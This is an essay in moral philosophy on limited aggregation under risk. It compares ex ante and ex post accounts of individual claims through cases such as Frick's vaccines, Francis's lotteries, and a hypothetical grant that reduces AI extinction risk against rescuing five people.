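# Limited aggregation under risk: when does a small chance of death count?

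## The choice to be judged and the ideas needed to judge it

Limited aggregation is a position in moral philosophy about when the interests of many people can together outweigh the interest of one. Its defenders hold that saving enough people from losing their legs can take priority over saving one person from death, but that saving people from a headache cannot, however many of them there are. Mann (2026) describes it as a middle ground between aggregation and its rejection. F. M. Kamm, T. M. Scanlon and Larry Temkin have defended versions of it since the 1990s. In the standard examples, everybody knows what will happen, but much of the recent argument is about choices in which nobody knows. Among the hardest are those where a great many people each face a very small chance of death.

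Suppose a funder can either make a grant that lowers by one in a billion the probability that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive, or pay to rescue five particular people who will otherwise certainly die. (The numbers are hypothetical, and the case leaves out future generations.) A common way to compare the two is by expected deaths, the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. Eight billion times one in a billion is eight, so the grant averts eight expected deaths and the rescue averts five. The five are also among the 8 billion, but this overlap changes the total by only a few billionths of a death.

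The comparison looks different if we take people one at a time. Each of the five stands to gain the rest of a life. Each of the 8 billion stands to gain a one-in-a-billion better chance of survival, which for someone with fifty years left averages about 1.6 seconds of life. Hardly anyone would think it right to let a stranger die to gain 1.6 seconds. The grant also has only a one-in-a-billion chance of saving anyone, so a funder who chooses it will almost certainly let five people die and save no one. But the loss people fear from extinction is the rest of their lives, not a second or two. If it happens, each of the 8 billion loses as much as each of the five would.

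Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, discusses a closely related case. Without help, a hundred Texans will certainly die, and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. A rescuer can help only one group. Helping the New Yorkers would prevent more expected deaths, 800 compared with 100. As Francis admits, nobody will ever face exactly this choice, but governments and philanthropists face rougher versions whenever they divide money between medical care now and preparation for a pandemic that may never come.

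### Three views about adding up

Philosophers in this debate use "claim" to mean a person's moral call on our help, grounded in what that person stands to lose without it. Some writers speak of complaints instead. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, treats the two as equivalent, so that someone with a strong claim to be rescued has a strong complaint if nobody comes.

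Three simple choices separate the main answers to the question of what to do when claims conflict. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, calls them Life for Headaches, Life for Legs and Life for Lives. In each, a rescuer can either save one man, Xavier, from death or help a crowd of other people. Without help, the people in the crowd will suffer minor headaches in Life for Headaches, lose their legs in Life for Legs, and die in Life for Lives, where there are a hundred of them.

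Full aggregation is the view that benefits and harms to different people can always be added up and compared by their totals. Even a headache is a harm, so on this view some number of headaches is worse than Xavier's death, and the rescuer who could prevent that many should let Xavier die. Utilitarians accept this. Voorhoeve (2015) observes in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* that most people who give extra weight to the worse off must accept it too, because a finite extra weight only raises the number of headaches needed.

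Full aggregation favours the grant by eight to five. Francis mentions a version that gives priority to people whose expected well-being is low. The five will die without help, so their expected well-being is as low as anyone's can be. If a given gain counts for more than 1.6 times as much when it goes to them, this version favours the rescue instead.

At the other extreme, Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, refuses to add up harms across people. He imagined owning a supply of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five others who could share it. All six will die without it. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of them an even chance, and would do the same for fifty against one. If the one patient were told that five deaths are worse than one, he would probably ask "Worse for whom?", and Taurek could find no satisfactory account of "worse" that didn't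 answer that question.

Taurek did allow numbers to matter indirectly, through prior agreement. A coast guard captain whose ship serves everyone on a volcanic island may have a duty to sail first to the end where most people are waiting, since the islanders could all have agreed beforehand to a policy that gives each of them the best chance of rescue. They have this reason to agree only while they do not know where they will be when the volcano erupts, so those who already live at the sparsely populated end lack it. The same reasoning applies to the grant. A person who did not know whether she was one of the five would prefer the grant, because she would run a 5-in-8-billion risk of dying for lack of the rescue and an 8-in-8-billion risk of dying for lack of the grant. But the five know they need the rescue, so they do not have this reason to prefer the grant.

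Flipping a coin is only one way of refusing to add claims together. Steuwer reserves the name "no aggregation" for another, the view that we should compare claims two at a time and never prefer a weaker claim to a stronger one. On that view, saving Xavier's life comes before saving any number of legs. Its supporters can still favour the larger group when the claims are equal, as in Life for Lives, by using a tie-breaking argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this argument with five swimmers stranded on one rock and one on another. If there were one swimmer on each rock, the two claims would balance. A lifeguard who still tosses a coin when there are five on one rock acts as if the other four were not there. Each of those four can object to this on her own behalf, without adding her claim to anyone else's.

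Scanlon is harder to place. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and that they may reject a principle only for reasons of their own, never on behalf of a group. In his best-known example, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a man called Jones and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him at once, the station would have to go off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. Scanlon expected readers to agree that Jones should not have to wait, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006) quoted the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup* during that year's tournament and doubted that they would.

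This looks like a rejection of aggregation. Yet in another passage, quoted in *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017), Scanlon lets the numbers count whenever the lesser harm is serious enough to be morally "relevant" to the greater. Tomlin remarks that Scanlon faces a difficulty in fitting this with a theory built on the reasons of single individuals. Later writers still adopted the term "relevant".

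It defines limited aggregation in the usual way, as the view that smaller claims may be added up against a larger claim only if each is relevant, meaning strong enough compared with the larger claim to count against it. Some writers, including Francis, call this view partial aggregation.

| The choice | Full aggregation | No aggregation | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life or many headaches | The headaches, if there are enough | The life | The life |
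| One life or many people's legs | The legs, if there are enough | The life | The legs, if there are enough |
| One life or a hundred lives | The hundred | A coin toss, or the hundred by the argument about ties | The hundred |

Many people find the last column right. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people on two similar choices, one between preventing a death and preventing cases of paraplegia, the other between preventing a death and preventing headaches. Of the respondents, 63.9% thought that enough paraplegias could outweigh the death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% would save the life both times, and only 4.1% thought that enough cases of either could outweigh the death. The respondents were mainly philosophy students in London and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that they may not be typical even of philosophers.

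### Why anyone would limit the adding

The usual reason is the separateness of persons. If one person has a thousand headaches, that person endures them all, but if a thousand people have one headache each, nobody endures a thousand. Taurek wrote, "Suffering is not additive in this way." Francis finds the same thought behind most opposition to full aggregation: a sum of headaches may exceed the harm of a death, but no person stands to suffer a harm of that size.

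Taken alone, the thought that nobody suffers the sum of different people's harms rules out too much for a limited aggregationist. It also counts against adding up a thousand people's lost legs, or five deaths, and Taurek drew that conclusion. Voorhoeve therefore adds a second idea, the equal value of each person's well-being, which is a reason to treat a thousand equal claims as a thousand times as important as one. The separateness of persons is a reason to compare competing claims one to one and satisfy the strongest. Voorhoeve's compromise is to add up only those claims that do not lead too far from the one-to-one verdict. His test for this is whether the person with the weaker claim could permissibly put it ahead of saving a stranger's life. One could do so to save one's legs, but not to avoid a headache.

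The philosopher John Halstead has objected that a compromise like this is designed to give the answers its author wanted. Voorhoeve replies that principles and judgments about cases may properly support each other, and that the line between legs and headaches comes from the one-to-one way of thinking itself. This reply is fair, but the position still depends partly on confident judgments about familiar harms, and few people have a confident judgment about one chance in a billion.

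The separateness of persons also doesn't clearly favor either answer in the grant case. Nobody suffers the sum of 8 billion tiny risks, just as nobody suffers the sum of many headaches. But if the catastrophe happens, 8 billion separate people each lose their life, whereas adding more headache sufferers never leaves anyone with something worse than a headache.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, gave limited aggregation the form that most of the later literature starts from, under the name Aggregate Relevant Claims. Francis condenses it into four steps:

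1. People have claims against harm, and a claim is stronger the greater the harm. (Voorhoeve also counts a claim as stronger the worse off the person would be without help.)
2. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. Otherwise it drops out.
4. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

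Suppose, for illustration, that a claim against death has a strength of 100, a claim against losing one's legs 20, and a claim against a headache 0.001. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. A claim therefore needs a strength of at least 10 to be relevant against Xavier's claim to be saved from death. Claims against losing one's legs meet this threshold, so they can be added together. Four add up to 80, so the rescuer saves Xavier, but six add up to 120, which is enough for the rescuer to save the legs instead. A million headache claims would add up to 1,000, so a full aggregationist would prevent the headaches. But each headache claim is below 10 and is excluded before the claims are added, so the rescuer saves Xavier.

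Because relevance depends on the strongest competing claim, adding an option can change the verdict even when nobody takes it. In Voorhoeve's example, a severed finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, a thousand paraplegias outweigh one death, and a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand paraplegias. A rescuer who can prevent either the billion severed fingers or the thousand paraplegias should save the fingers. If the rescuer has a third option of saving one person from death, the fingers no longer count and the rescuer should prevent the paraplegias, though the person facing death still gets no help.

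Several critics think this absurd. Voorhoeve answers with an analogy. Someone with a spare room may keep it empty rather than take in an asylum seeker. If an old friend then asks for the room, citing a promise the owner made, the owner may no longer keep it empty but may still give it to the asylum seeker. The friend's claim rules out an option even though the claim need not be met, and a claim against death may do the same.

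Tomlin raises a different difficulty for cases where people on the same side have claims of different strengths. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment outweigh one person facing death, and ten people facing mild impairment then join each side. Suppose also that mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. If we test each claim against the strongest claim on the opposite side, the ten who join the dying person count and the ten who join the other group do not, though one would expect equal additions to cancel. Neither difficulty arises in the grant case, because it has two options and the claims on each side are alike, but a funder with a mixed portfolio would face both.

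### When nobody knows what will happen

Voorhoeve explicitly discusses only decisions under certainty, but the outcome of the grant is uncertain. The first step is to work out how much each person would lose without help. Each of the 8 billion would lose either a whole life or nothing, depending on whether this is the one case in a billion in which the grant averts the catastrophe. If it is, 8 billion claims of 100 face five claims of 100 and the funder should make the grant; otherwise, only the five have claims. Steuwer calls this way of applying the view "actualist", because it depends on what actually results, and rejects it as useless to anyone who has to decide before the result is known.

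Treating every possible death as a certain one would be no better. As Lazar points out, it would be absurd to give the tiny chance of killing somebody on a drive to the shops the same weight as a certain killing. At some point, the improbability of a death has to reduce the weight of the claim, which philosophers call discounting. They disagree about what to discount, and Steuwer's example of a mine accident shows the disagreement in its simplest form. Anne is trapped in a mineshaft, and the money that would certainly rescue her could instead cure a very large number of sore throats. In a variant, one miner is certainly trapped and a rescue will certainly succeed, but nobody knows which of a large group of miners is trapped.

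The *ex ante* reading of limited aggregation measures each person's claim by how much the act changes that person's expected well-being before anyone knows the outcome. If we know that the trapped miner is Anne, her claim is 100 and no number of sore throats can outweigh it. But if the trapped miner is equally likely to be any one of 100,000 people, each has a one-in-100,000 chance of being saved by the rescue, and so a claim of only 0.001. If a sore throat is as bad as a headache, a claim to avoid one is also 0.001. The sore throats then become relevant, and slightly more than 100,000 of them outweigh the rescue, although somebody will certainly die without it. Steuwer still thinks the case for the *ex ante* reading is strong, partly because its rivals have been so hard to state precisely.

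On the *ex post* reading, claims depend on the harms people suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever the victims turn out to be. Either Anne is in the shaft, or Beth is, or Carla is. Each possibility is a state of the world, a way things may be regardless of what we do, and in every state somebody has a claim of 100. So the rescue takes priority over the sore throats, just as it did when we knew who was in the shaft. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, traces this reading to Scanlon's original theory and finds problems with both readings. *Ex ante* views give moral weight to who is at risk, which seems irrelevant, while *ex post* views have counterintuitive results for some risks that a society imposes on its members.

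The mine is only a partial guide to the grant, because some miner will certainly die without the rescue, whereas the risk from AI is all-or-nothing and the grant will very probably save nobody. So we can't assume that the *ex ante* reading favours the five and the *ex post* reading favours the grant. Francis notes that the most common versions of both readings would have us save the Texans.

To judge the grant, we have to measure the claims and then decide which ones count. On the invented scale, each of the 8 billion people has a claim of 100 if we go by the death that may follow, and of 0.0000001 if we go by the change in that person's chances. The threshold for counting against certain death was 10, which is a hundred million times larger than 0.0000001, so a threshold would have to be very low for the smaller claim to count.

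The totals depend on when we apply the discount. If we discount first, all 8 billion claims are excluded and the five win by 500 to 0. If we admit the claims at 100 and discount them afterwards, they add up to 800, which favors the grant. We still have to choose whether to judge this grant alone or a long run of choices like it. A single drive to the shops endangers hardly anyone, but Lazar observes that if enough of us face enough such choices, somebody is sure to die for comparatively trivial benefits.

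## Measuring a claim by the change in one person's chance of dying

On the *ex ante* reading, a funder lists the people whom the choice could affect and calculates each person's expected well-being under each option. To do this, the funder multiplies how well the person would fare in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then adds up the results. The size of the person's claim is the difference in their expected well-being between the two options. In a simple case from Lazar, Xavier is sure to live under one option and has an even chance of dying under the other, so his claim is half as strong as a claim against certain death. The funder then tests claims measured this way for relevance.

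In the grant case, suppose everybody has forty years left, or about 1.26 billion seconds. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing them is an expected loss of about 1.3 seconds. On the invented scale, each claim to the grant is one ten-thousandth as strong as a claim against a headache. Any threshold that keeps headaches from counting against a death will therefore exclude all 8 billion claims, and the funder should rescue the five.

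Adding people to the larger group makes no difference. If 8 trillion people were at risk, the grant would avert 8,000 expected deaths, but the funder should still rescue the five. It also doesn't matter whether people would die together or separately. If the risk struck each of the 8 billion independently, the grant would almost certainly save several lives, but each person's claim would still be worth 1.3 seconds.

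### Frick's vaccines

Frick (2015) gives the best-known defence of this measure in *Contractualism and social risk*. Frick is a contractualist and so, like Scanlon, asks whether we can justify an act to each person it affects, one at a time. He holds that we should satisfy the strongest individual claim and never add up weaker claims against it, but a limited aggregationist can adopt his measure without that rule. His main examples concern a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. Rüger (2018) compares the vaccines in these examples in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

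| Vaccine | What it does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs | None |
| Vaccine 2 | Gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying | About 1,000, and nobody can know whose |
| Vaccine 3 | Fully protects 999,000 children, but does nothing for 1,000 whose genes make it useless | 1,000 children whom we can name |

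Frick would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. Suppose that for one child, Ann, a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives Ann 8 for certain and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would pick Vaccine 2. The calculation is the same for every other child, and treating more children does not change what is best for Ann. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can therefore tell each child, including those who end up dying, that we did what was best for that child given what we knew, which we couldn't tell any of them if we chose Vaccine 1.

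This rests on the *ex ante* Pareto principle, that we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any alternative does. Vaccine 3 doesn't meet this condition. About as many children die as with Vaccine 2, but a thousand of them could object beforehand that it offers them nothing. Frick distinguishes between knowing that someone will die and knowing that a particular person will die. He would choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3. A limited aggregationist who thinks a paralysed leg is relevant to a death might disagree, because Vaccine 3 would spare 999,000 children from paralysis.

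Rüger finds this argument "very seductive" but rejects it. The argument explains why we may vaccinate large populations, build roads and let aircraft fly, even though someone will almost certainly die as a result. But it works only where one option is best for everyone, and the grant isn't, because the five will die if the funder makes it.

Frick has another argument for choices in which people's interests conflict. A miner called Jones will die unless we pay for a costly rescue. The same money would make the mine safer for the hundred other people who will work there, lowering each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would prevent two expected deaths. Frick first compares Jones with one other person, Bob, whose risk we could lower from 3% to 1%. Clearly we should save Jones. Each of the hundred miners has the same claim as Bob, so none of them has a claim as strong as Jones's.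 If we may not add their claims together, we should save Jones. Limited aggregation gives the same result with the threshold used so far, since someone whose risk of death we could lower by two percentage points has a claim of strength 2, and a claim needs a strength of 10 to count against certain death.

Frick thinks that anyone who sides with the hundred must believe that Bob's claim somehow grows when other people run the same risk. Rüger replies that adding up risks is different from adding up headaches. However many people have headaches, nobody suffers anything worse than a headache, but the more people work in an unsafe mine, the likelier it is that one of them will die. Rüger calculates about a 60% chance that at least two miners would die because the safety work was not done. This reply is weaker in the grant case, where the small risks will almost certainly kill nobody but, if they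 kill anyone, will kill 8 billion people.

Rüger's main objection is that using the *ex ante* measure can mean sacrificing a life for minor benefits to others. In his example, a villain holds twenty-six hostages, each in a glass box. One box is weak, and if he shoots at it, the person inside will die. The other twenty-five have heavier glass, which will stop the bullets but shatter and permanently disfigure the people inside. We must choose whether he shoots at the weak box or at the other twenty-five. Rüger sets a disfigured life at 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, we should protect her, because death is so much worse than losing half a point. But if the boxes are opaque and each hostage is equally likely to be in the weak one, each has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. According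 to the *ex ante* Pareto principle, we should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box.

Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should change what we ought to do. The answer also depends on the number of hostages. With nineteen people in the strong boxes instead of twenty-five, the calculation would favour protecting the person in the weak box, although the death and the disfigurements would be just as bad as before. Rüger thinks this looks like adding up small harms, which contractualists wanted to avoid. Frick accepts that numbers matter in this way, because they change each person's prospects, and calls this counting the numbers without aggregating.

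The grant case has the same feature. If nobody knew who the five were, the grant would be in everyone's interest, so Frick's argument would favour it. Once someone found out, the argument would no longer apply, and comparing the five's claims with everyone else's would favour the rescue. Frick does treat probability as a matter of what we know. He thinks we may still use a vaccine that will fail in children with a rare gene if testing every child for the gene would cost too much.

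### One life against eight hundred

The best-known objection to the *ex ante* reading concerns choices in which many people will certainly die but nobody yet knows which. In one of Francis's cases, a lottery will pick eight hundred of eight million New Yorkers. We can save either those eight hundred or a Californian called Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being picked, so each has a claim of 0.01, while Ted has a claim of 100. If claims that small are irrelevant, we should save Ted and let eight hundred people die.

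In Francis's more extreme version of the case, the lottery will kill a trillion of the quintillion inhabitants of Andromeda, who have the same moral status as humans. Ted stands to lose only his left hand. Each Andromedan's risk is one in a million, which seems too small to count against the certain loss of a hand, so the *ex ante* reading appears to favour saving Ted's hand over a trillion lives. Francis regards this as a *reductio*. Lazar similarly objects that on this reading we should spare one person a 50% chance of death rather than spare any number of people a one-in-ten-million chance, however many deaths that would prevent.

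Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, defends a bias of this kind, though with smaller numbers. Suppose we can either save one man's leg or protect forty million Californians from a random process that will kill ten of them, so that each Californian's risk is one in four million. If one of them could save the man's leg by calling an ambulance, she would have to do so, even if this created a one-in-four-million chance that the ambulance would kill her. Steuwer argues that since she may not put her own small risk ahead of his leg, she can hardly complain when somebody else declines to do it for her.

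Steuwer also points out that the opposite view leads to circular preferences. Imagine a vaccine that would spare every Californian a two-month limp but would kill about ten of them. Most people would allow it, and so prefer preventing the limps to saving ten unknown lives. They would also save one person's leg before preventing any number of temporary limps. If they also prefer saving ten unknown lives to saving the leg, their preferences form a circle. Steuwer would break it by giving up the preference for the ten lives over the leg. Francis answers a similar argument of Steuwer's by noting that limited aggregation already produces such circles when there is no risk, so avoiding them is a poor reason to give up this particular preference.

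Even Steuwer accepts limits on the bias. Many people who believe in rights think we may violate a right to prevent a catastrophe, and Steuwer suggests that enough statistical deaths could likewise override an individual's complaint. There would presumably be enough in the case of the trillion Andromedans.

Frick makes a similar concession. If a thousand other people worked in Jones's mine, rescuing him would mean twenty expected deaths, and Frick agrees that at some such number we should let Jones die. He accounts for this with a pluralist view, on which individual complaints give us what he calls reasons of equity, but we also have reasons to promote people's well-being, which can outweigh the reasons of equity when far more lives are at stake on one side. These reasons to promote well-being would probably not be enough to justify the grant. It averts only 1.6 times as many expected deaths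 as the rescue, whereas improving safety for a hundred miners averts twice as many as rescuing Jones, and Frick would still rescue Jones.

Pluralism of this kind has a further problem. As Lazar argues, following Joe Horton, if total well-being can outweigh equity, then some number of headaches must outweigh a death, and limited aggregation has lost its point. Frick recognises that the well-being part of his theory must not have this result. It would have to let the eight hundred New Yorkers outweigh Ted while preventing any number of headaches from doing so. But Francis observes that a principle that could do this across risky cases would itself be a theory of limited aggregation under risk, which is what the *ex ante* reading was supposed to provide. We would be "back to square one", and it would be unclear why we still needed reasons of equity. (Francis's own theory keeps the *ex ante*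 measure for a claim's strength but not for deciding whether it is relevant.)

Rüger adds that defenders of the rival *ex post* reading could also appeal to well-being whenever their view gave an unwelcome answer, so the appeal gives Frick no advantage. Appealing to well-being would not help with the glass boxes either, because total well-being is also higher if the villain kills one person than if he disfigures twenty-five.

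These arguments don't rule out giving certain death some special weight compared with a small risk. Francis allows that the difference between Ted's position and a New Yorker's may matter morally, but not enough to justify eight hundred deaths. The arguments also don't settle the grant case. In the lottery, eight hundred people are sure to die if we save Ted, whereas the funder who rescues the five will almost certainly cause no deaths. One could reject the *ex ante* answer about New York because those eight hundred deaths are certain, and still prefer the rescue.

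### Chance and ignorance

Steuwer's version of the *ex ante* reading discounts a person's claim when it is a matter of objective chance whether they will be harmed, but not when we merely don't know whether they will be. Two of Michael Otsuka's examples show the difference. To stop a comet carrying a deadly pathogen, a government must release a hazard over either Florida or California. In Florida, a man named Bob Johnson will lose a leg. In California, exactly one of forty million people will die. In *Dust*, the victim will be the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, though nobody knows who that is. In *Wheel*, the victim will depend on the spin of a giant roulette wheel in the sky, and nothing determines the result in advance.

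As far as anyone knows, each Californian has a one-in-forty-million chance of dying in both cases, so Frick's measure favours protecting Bob's leg in both. Steuwer agrees about *Wheel* but not about *Dust*, where the Californian with the predisposition is already a particular person facing certain death. On Steuwer's view, not knowing who this person is gives us no reason to discount their claim, because we owe it to people to act in ways we could justify to them, even if we can't find them to do it. Steuwer calls the victim in *Dust* doomed and the victim in *Wheel* luckless, and thinks a luckless victim has the weaker complaint because they really did have a chance of surviving.

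Steuwer supports this with a story that Anatol Rapoport told about an Allied air base in the Second World War, though Rapoport could not vouch for it. Only one pilot in four survived the missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots, chosen by lot, would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would have stayed behind. This would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival before the draw, yet the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the plan is objectionable because it dooms particular pilots, and would be just as objectionable if nobody knew which planes carried the bombs. A fair draw doesn't remove the objection, because Steuwer, like Frick, wants each separate act in a plan to be justifiable to everyone it affects.

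Steuwer argues that victims can be luckless rather than doomed even if the laws of physics are deterministic, because chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. The positions of all the particles may determine how a coin will land, but the history of people, coins and tables does not, and people make choices at this higher level. Heads therefore has an objective chance of one half before the toss. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the only uncertainty left is ignorance of the result.

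Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, doubts that this difference between chance and ignorance is what matters morally. If someone spins the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, where the bullet ends up is a matter of chance. Once the cylinder stops, we are merely ignorant of where the bullet is, so the kind of risk depends on which moment we consider. Zameska, who works with the *ex post* reading, asks instead whether we know that there is a person to whom we owe a justification. Someone standing in front of the revolver certainly exists, whereas a closed box with a one-in-six chance of containing someone may be empty. Zameska would therefore destroy the box rather than pull the trigger. This gives contractualists a reason to favour some identified victims, but apparently no reason to favour the five over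 the 8 billion, since all of them certainly exist.

The risk that AI kills everyone seems to involve both chance and ignorance. It depends partly on what companies and governments will do. Steuwer treats the next presidential election as a matter of chance because nothing at the level of human behaviour yet settles it, and the same seems true of these decisions. But the risk may also depend on facts that are already fixed, such as whether a certain way of training AI systems produces ones that people can control. If so, we are ignorant of something already settled, as with the gene. A funder's estimate of one in a billion would then combine both kinds of uncertainty.

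Insofar as the risk is a matter of chance, each of the 8 billion people has a claim worth 1.3 seconds, as before. Insofar as it comes from our ignorance, either the grant would avert the catastrophe and 8 billion doomed people have full claims to it, or it wouldn't and nobody has a claim. In *Dust* we know that someone is doomed and lack only the name, but with AI we don't know whether anyone is, and we can't find out by describing a person. If we discount the 8 billion full claims for our doubt about whether anybody has them, each shrinks to 1.3 seconds again, which is too little to pass the threshold.

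Steuwer's distinction matters more for the five. Suppose they are already certain to die without the rescue, but nobody knows who they are. Frick's measure then favours the grant. Under Steuwer's version, each of the five still has a full claim, so the funder should pay for the rescue.

### Which name to use

So far we have assumed that each person has a single level of expected well-being under each option. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person. The difficulty comes from a puzzle about names raised by the logician Gottlob Frege. In the usual example, an official who does not know that Superman is Clark Kent is thinking of spraying a newspaper office with a strong pesticide. The official believes that Clark Kent, who works there, would probably fall ill, and that Superman almost certainly would not. The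 official therefore has two estimates of what the same man stands to lose.

The same thing can happen without a secret identity. Steuwer adapts one of Mahtani's cases, in which a doctor must give the same drug to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease X and the other disease Y, but the doctor doesn't know which has which. Suppose, for illustration, that drug A would leave the patient with X at a well-being of 10 and the patient with Y at 4, while drug B would leave both at 6. If the doctor thinks of them as Deborah and Eric, each has an expected well-being of 7 with drug A and 6 with drug B, so drug A is better for both. If the doctor thinks of them as the patient with X and the patient with Y, drug A is better for one and worse for the other. The *ex ante* Pareto principle therefore supports drug A under the first pair of labels but doesn't settle the choice under the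 second.

Mahtani argues in *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle* that such cases are common, because almost every choice between policies allows several rival ways of picking out the same people. One possible answer, which Mahtani recommends in *Names that contain multitudes*, is to make the principle take all of these ways into account. Drug A would then count as better for everyone only if it were better for each patient under every way of referring to them, and it isn't.

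Luc Bovens objects, in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, that Mahtani's proposal would stop us from using lotteries as a fair way to share things out. A coin toss for a single dose of medicine gives Ann and Ben an even chance each, but it is certain to give the dose to "the winner" and not to "the loser". If those descriptions count as much as names do, the equality that made the toss fair disappears. Frick's argument for Vaccine 2 would face the same problem, because the vaccine is not in the interest of "the first child it fails".

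Steuwer would admit only descriptions that pick out a particular person before we act. "The patient with X" does so, and the doctor should therefore recognise that the patients' interests conflict, but "the winner" does not while the coin is still in the air. This restriction preserves fair lotteries, and also Vaccine 2 if the vaccine's failures are truly random. It also makes the *ex ante* reading depend on the distinction between chance and ignorance that Zameska questions.

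The choice of names creates no special difficulty for the 8 billion people in the grant case. They will all live or all die, so the risk from AI is the same for Deborah, the patient with X and the oldest person in Peru. Describing any of them differently therefore cannot turn a 1.3-second claim into a large one.

### Ranking charities by individual claims

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, applies the *ex ante* measure to philanthropy. It asks whether a contractualist donor should reduce the risk of human extinction or support charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bed nets. Donors who want to do the most good usually compare expected benefits. Fischer and his co-author would instead have them maximise something like the relevant claims satisfied per dollar, weighted by strength. A claim's strength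 depends largely on how much the donation raises the claimant's expected well-being.

In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and two hundred other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all two hundred. Helping the two hundred would prevent two expected deaths, while helping Amy would prevent only half of one. They conclude that Amy's claim probably wins anyway, because it is fifty times as strong as any of the others. They apply the same reasoning to extinction. They write that efforts to prevent it are commonly assumed to lower the risk by about one basis point, or one in ten thousand, which does little for any particular person. The grant would lower the risk by only a hundred-thousandth as much. Francis notes that Emma Curran has made a related argument about tiny chances of benefiting future generations.

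Rethink Priorities concedes in its post that work on AI "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" if extinction from AI is likely enough and a donation can reduce the risk by enough, but it doubts that most people hold views that would justify this. The reduction needed depends on what the money could do instead. If the money could save people who would otherwise certainly die, and the threshold is one tenth, a donation to AI work would have to lower each person's chance of death by at least ten percentage points before that person's claim counted at all.

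Bed nets would fail that test too. As the post acknowledges, AMF's nets go to a large group of people, most of whom would have survived without them, and each net lowers one person's risk by a fairly small amount. If a donor could instead rescue five people from certain death, the *ex ante* reading could require the donor to ignore the claims of everyone who might receive a net, even if the nets would save many more than five lives.

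## Measuring a claim by the death that may follow

Critics of the *ex ante* reading often start from cases in which we know that somebody will be hurt but not who. Sophia Reibetanz described one in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), which Suikkanen quotes. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it and be badly injured. You have the only device that can find the mine, but you will catch pneumonia if you go out to use it. Reibetanz stipulates that the injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

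On the *ex ante* reading, each labourer has a 1% chance of that injury, so their claim is only a tenth as strong as yours. If we compare claims one at a time, you may stay in bed. A limited aggregationist with a threshold of one tenth could add up the hundred claims, but if a thousand people worked in the field, each claim would be a hundredth as strong as yours and would fall below the threshold. Reibetanz thinks it is a mistake to discount the claims in this way, because we know from the start that one labourer will be injured, and it makes no moral difference which one. Not knowing who it will be therefore gives us no reason to discount that person's claim, which is ten times as strong as yours.

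Scanlon originally had a different reason for looking at outcomes. A rule might force a few people, picked at random, to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Before anyone is picked, nearly everyone can expect to gain from the rule, because the research will probably help them and they will probably not be chosen. Nobody could object on the basis of their prospects, but the people experimented on surely could object to what happens to them. Frick replies that we must be able to justify each stage of a practice to the people it affects at that stage, and we could not justify the experiments to their unwilling subjects. Suikkanen notes that Scanlon has since accepted the *ex ante* view.

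Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017) contains a case with the same individual risk as the grant. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, restates it. A villain has kidnapped one person and ten billion others, and we must choose whether he cuts off the one person's hand or kills ten of the others at random. Each of the ten billion has a one-in-a-billion chance of dying, which gives them a much weaker claim than someone who is certain to lose a hand. On the *ex ante* reading, we should therefore save the hand and let ten people die.

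The villain might pick his ten victims in an astronomical number of ways, and in every case we would think it better if the other person had lost a hand. Rüger argues that we should then choose the lost hand now, since we already know we would regret the alternative.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve build a general argument on this thought in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013). Steuwer illustrates it with two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind without treatment. One treatment gives both of them impaired vision, with a well-being of 0.8 each. The other gives one boy perfect vision, with a well-being of 1, and leaves the other at 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get the better result. This risky treatment gives each boy an expected well-being of 0.825, so both would want it. But an egalitarian who knew that Adam would get the better result would choose the equal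 treatment for Bill's sake, and one who knew that Bill would get it would choose the equal treatment for Adam's. Since an egalitarian would choose the equal treatment in either case, they can choose it without knowing which boy would benefit from the risky one.

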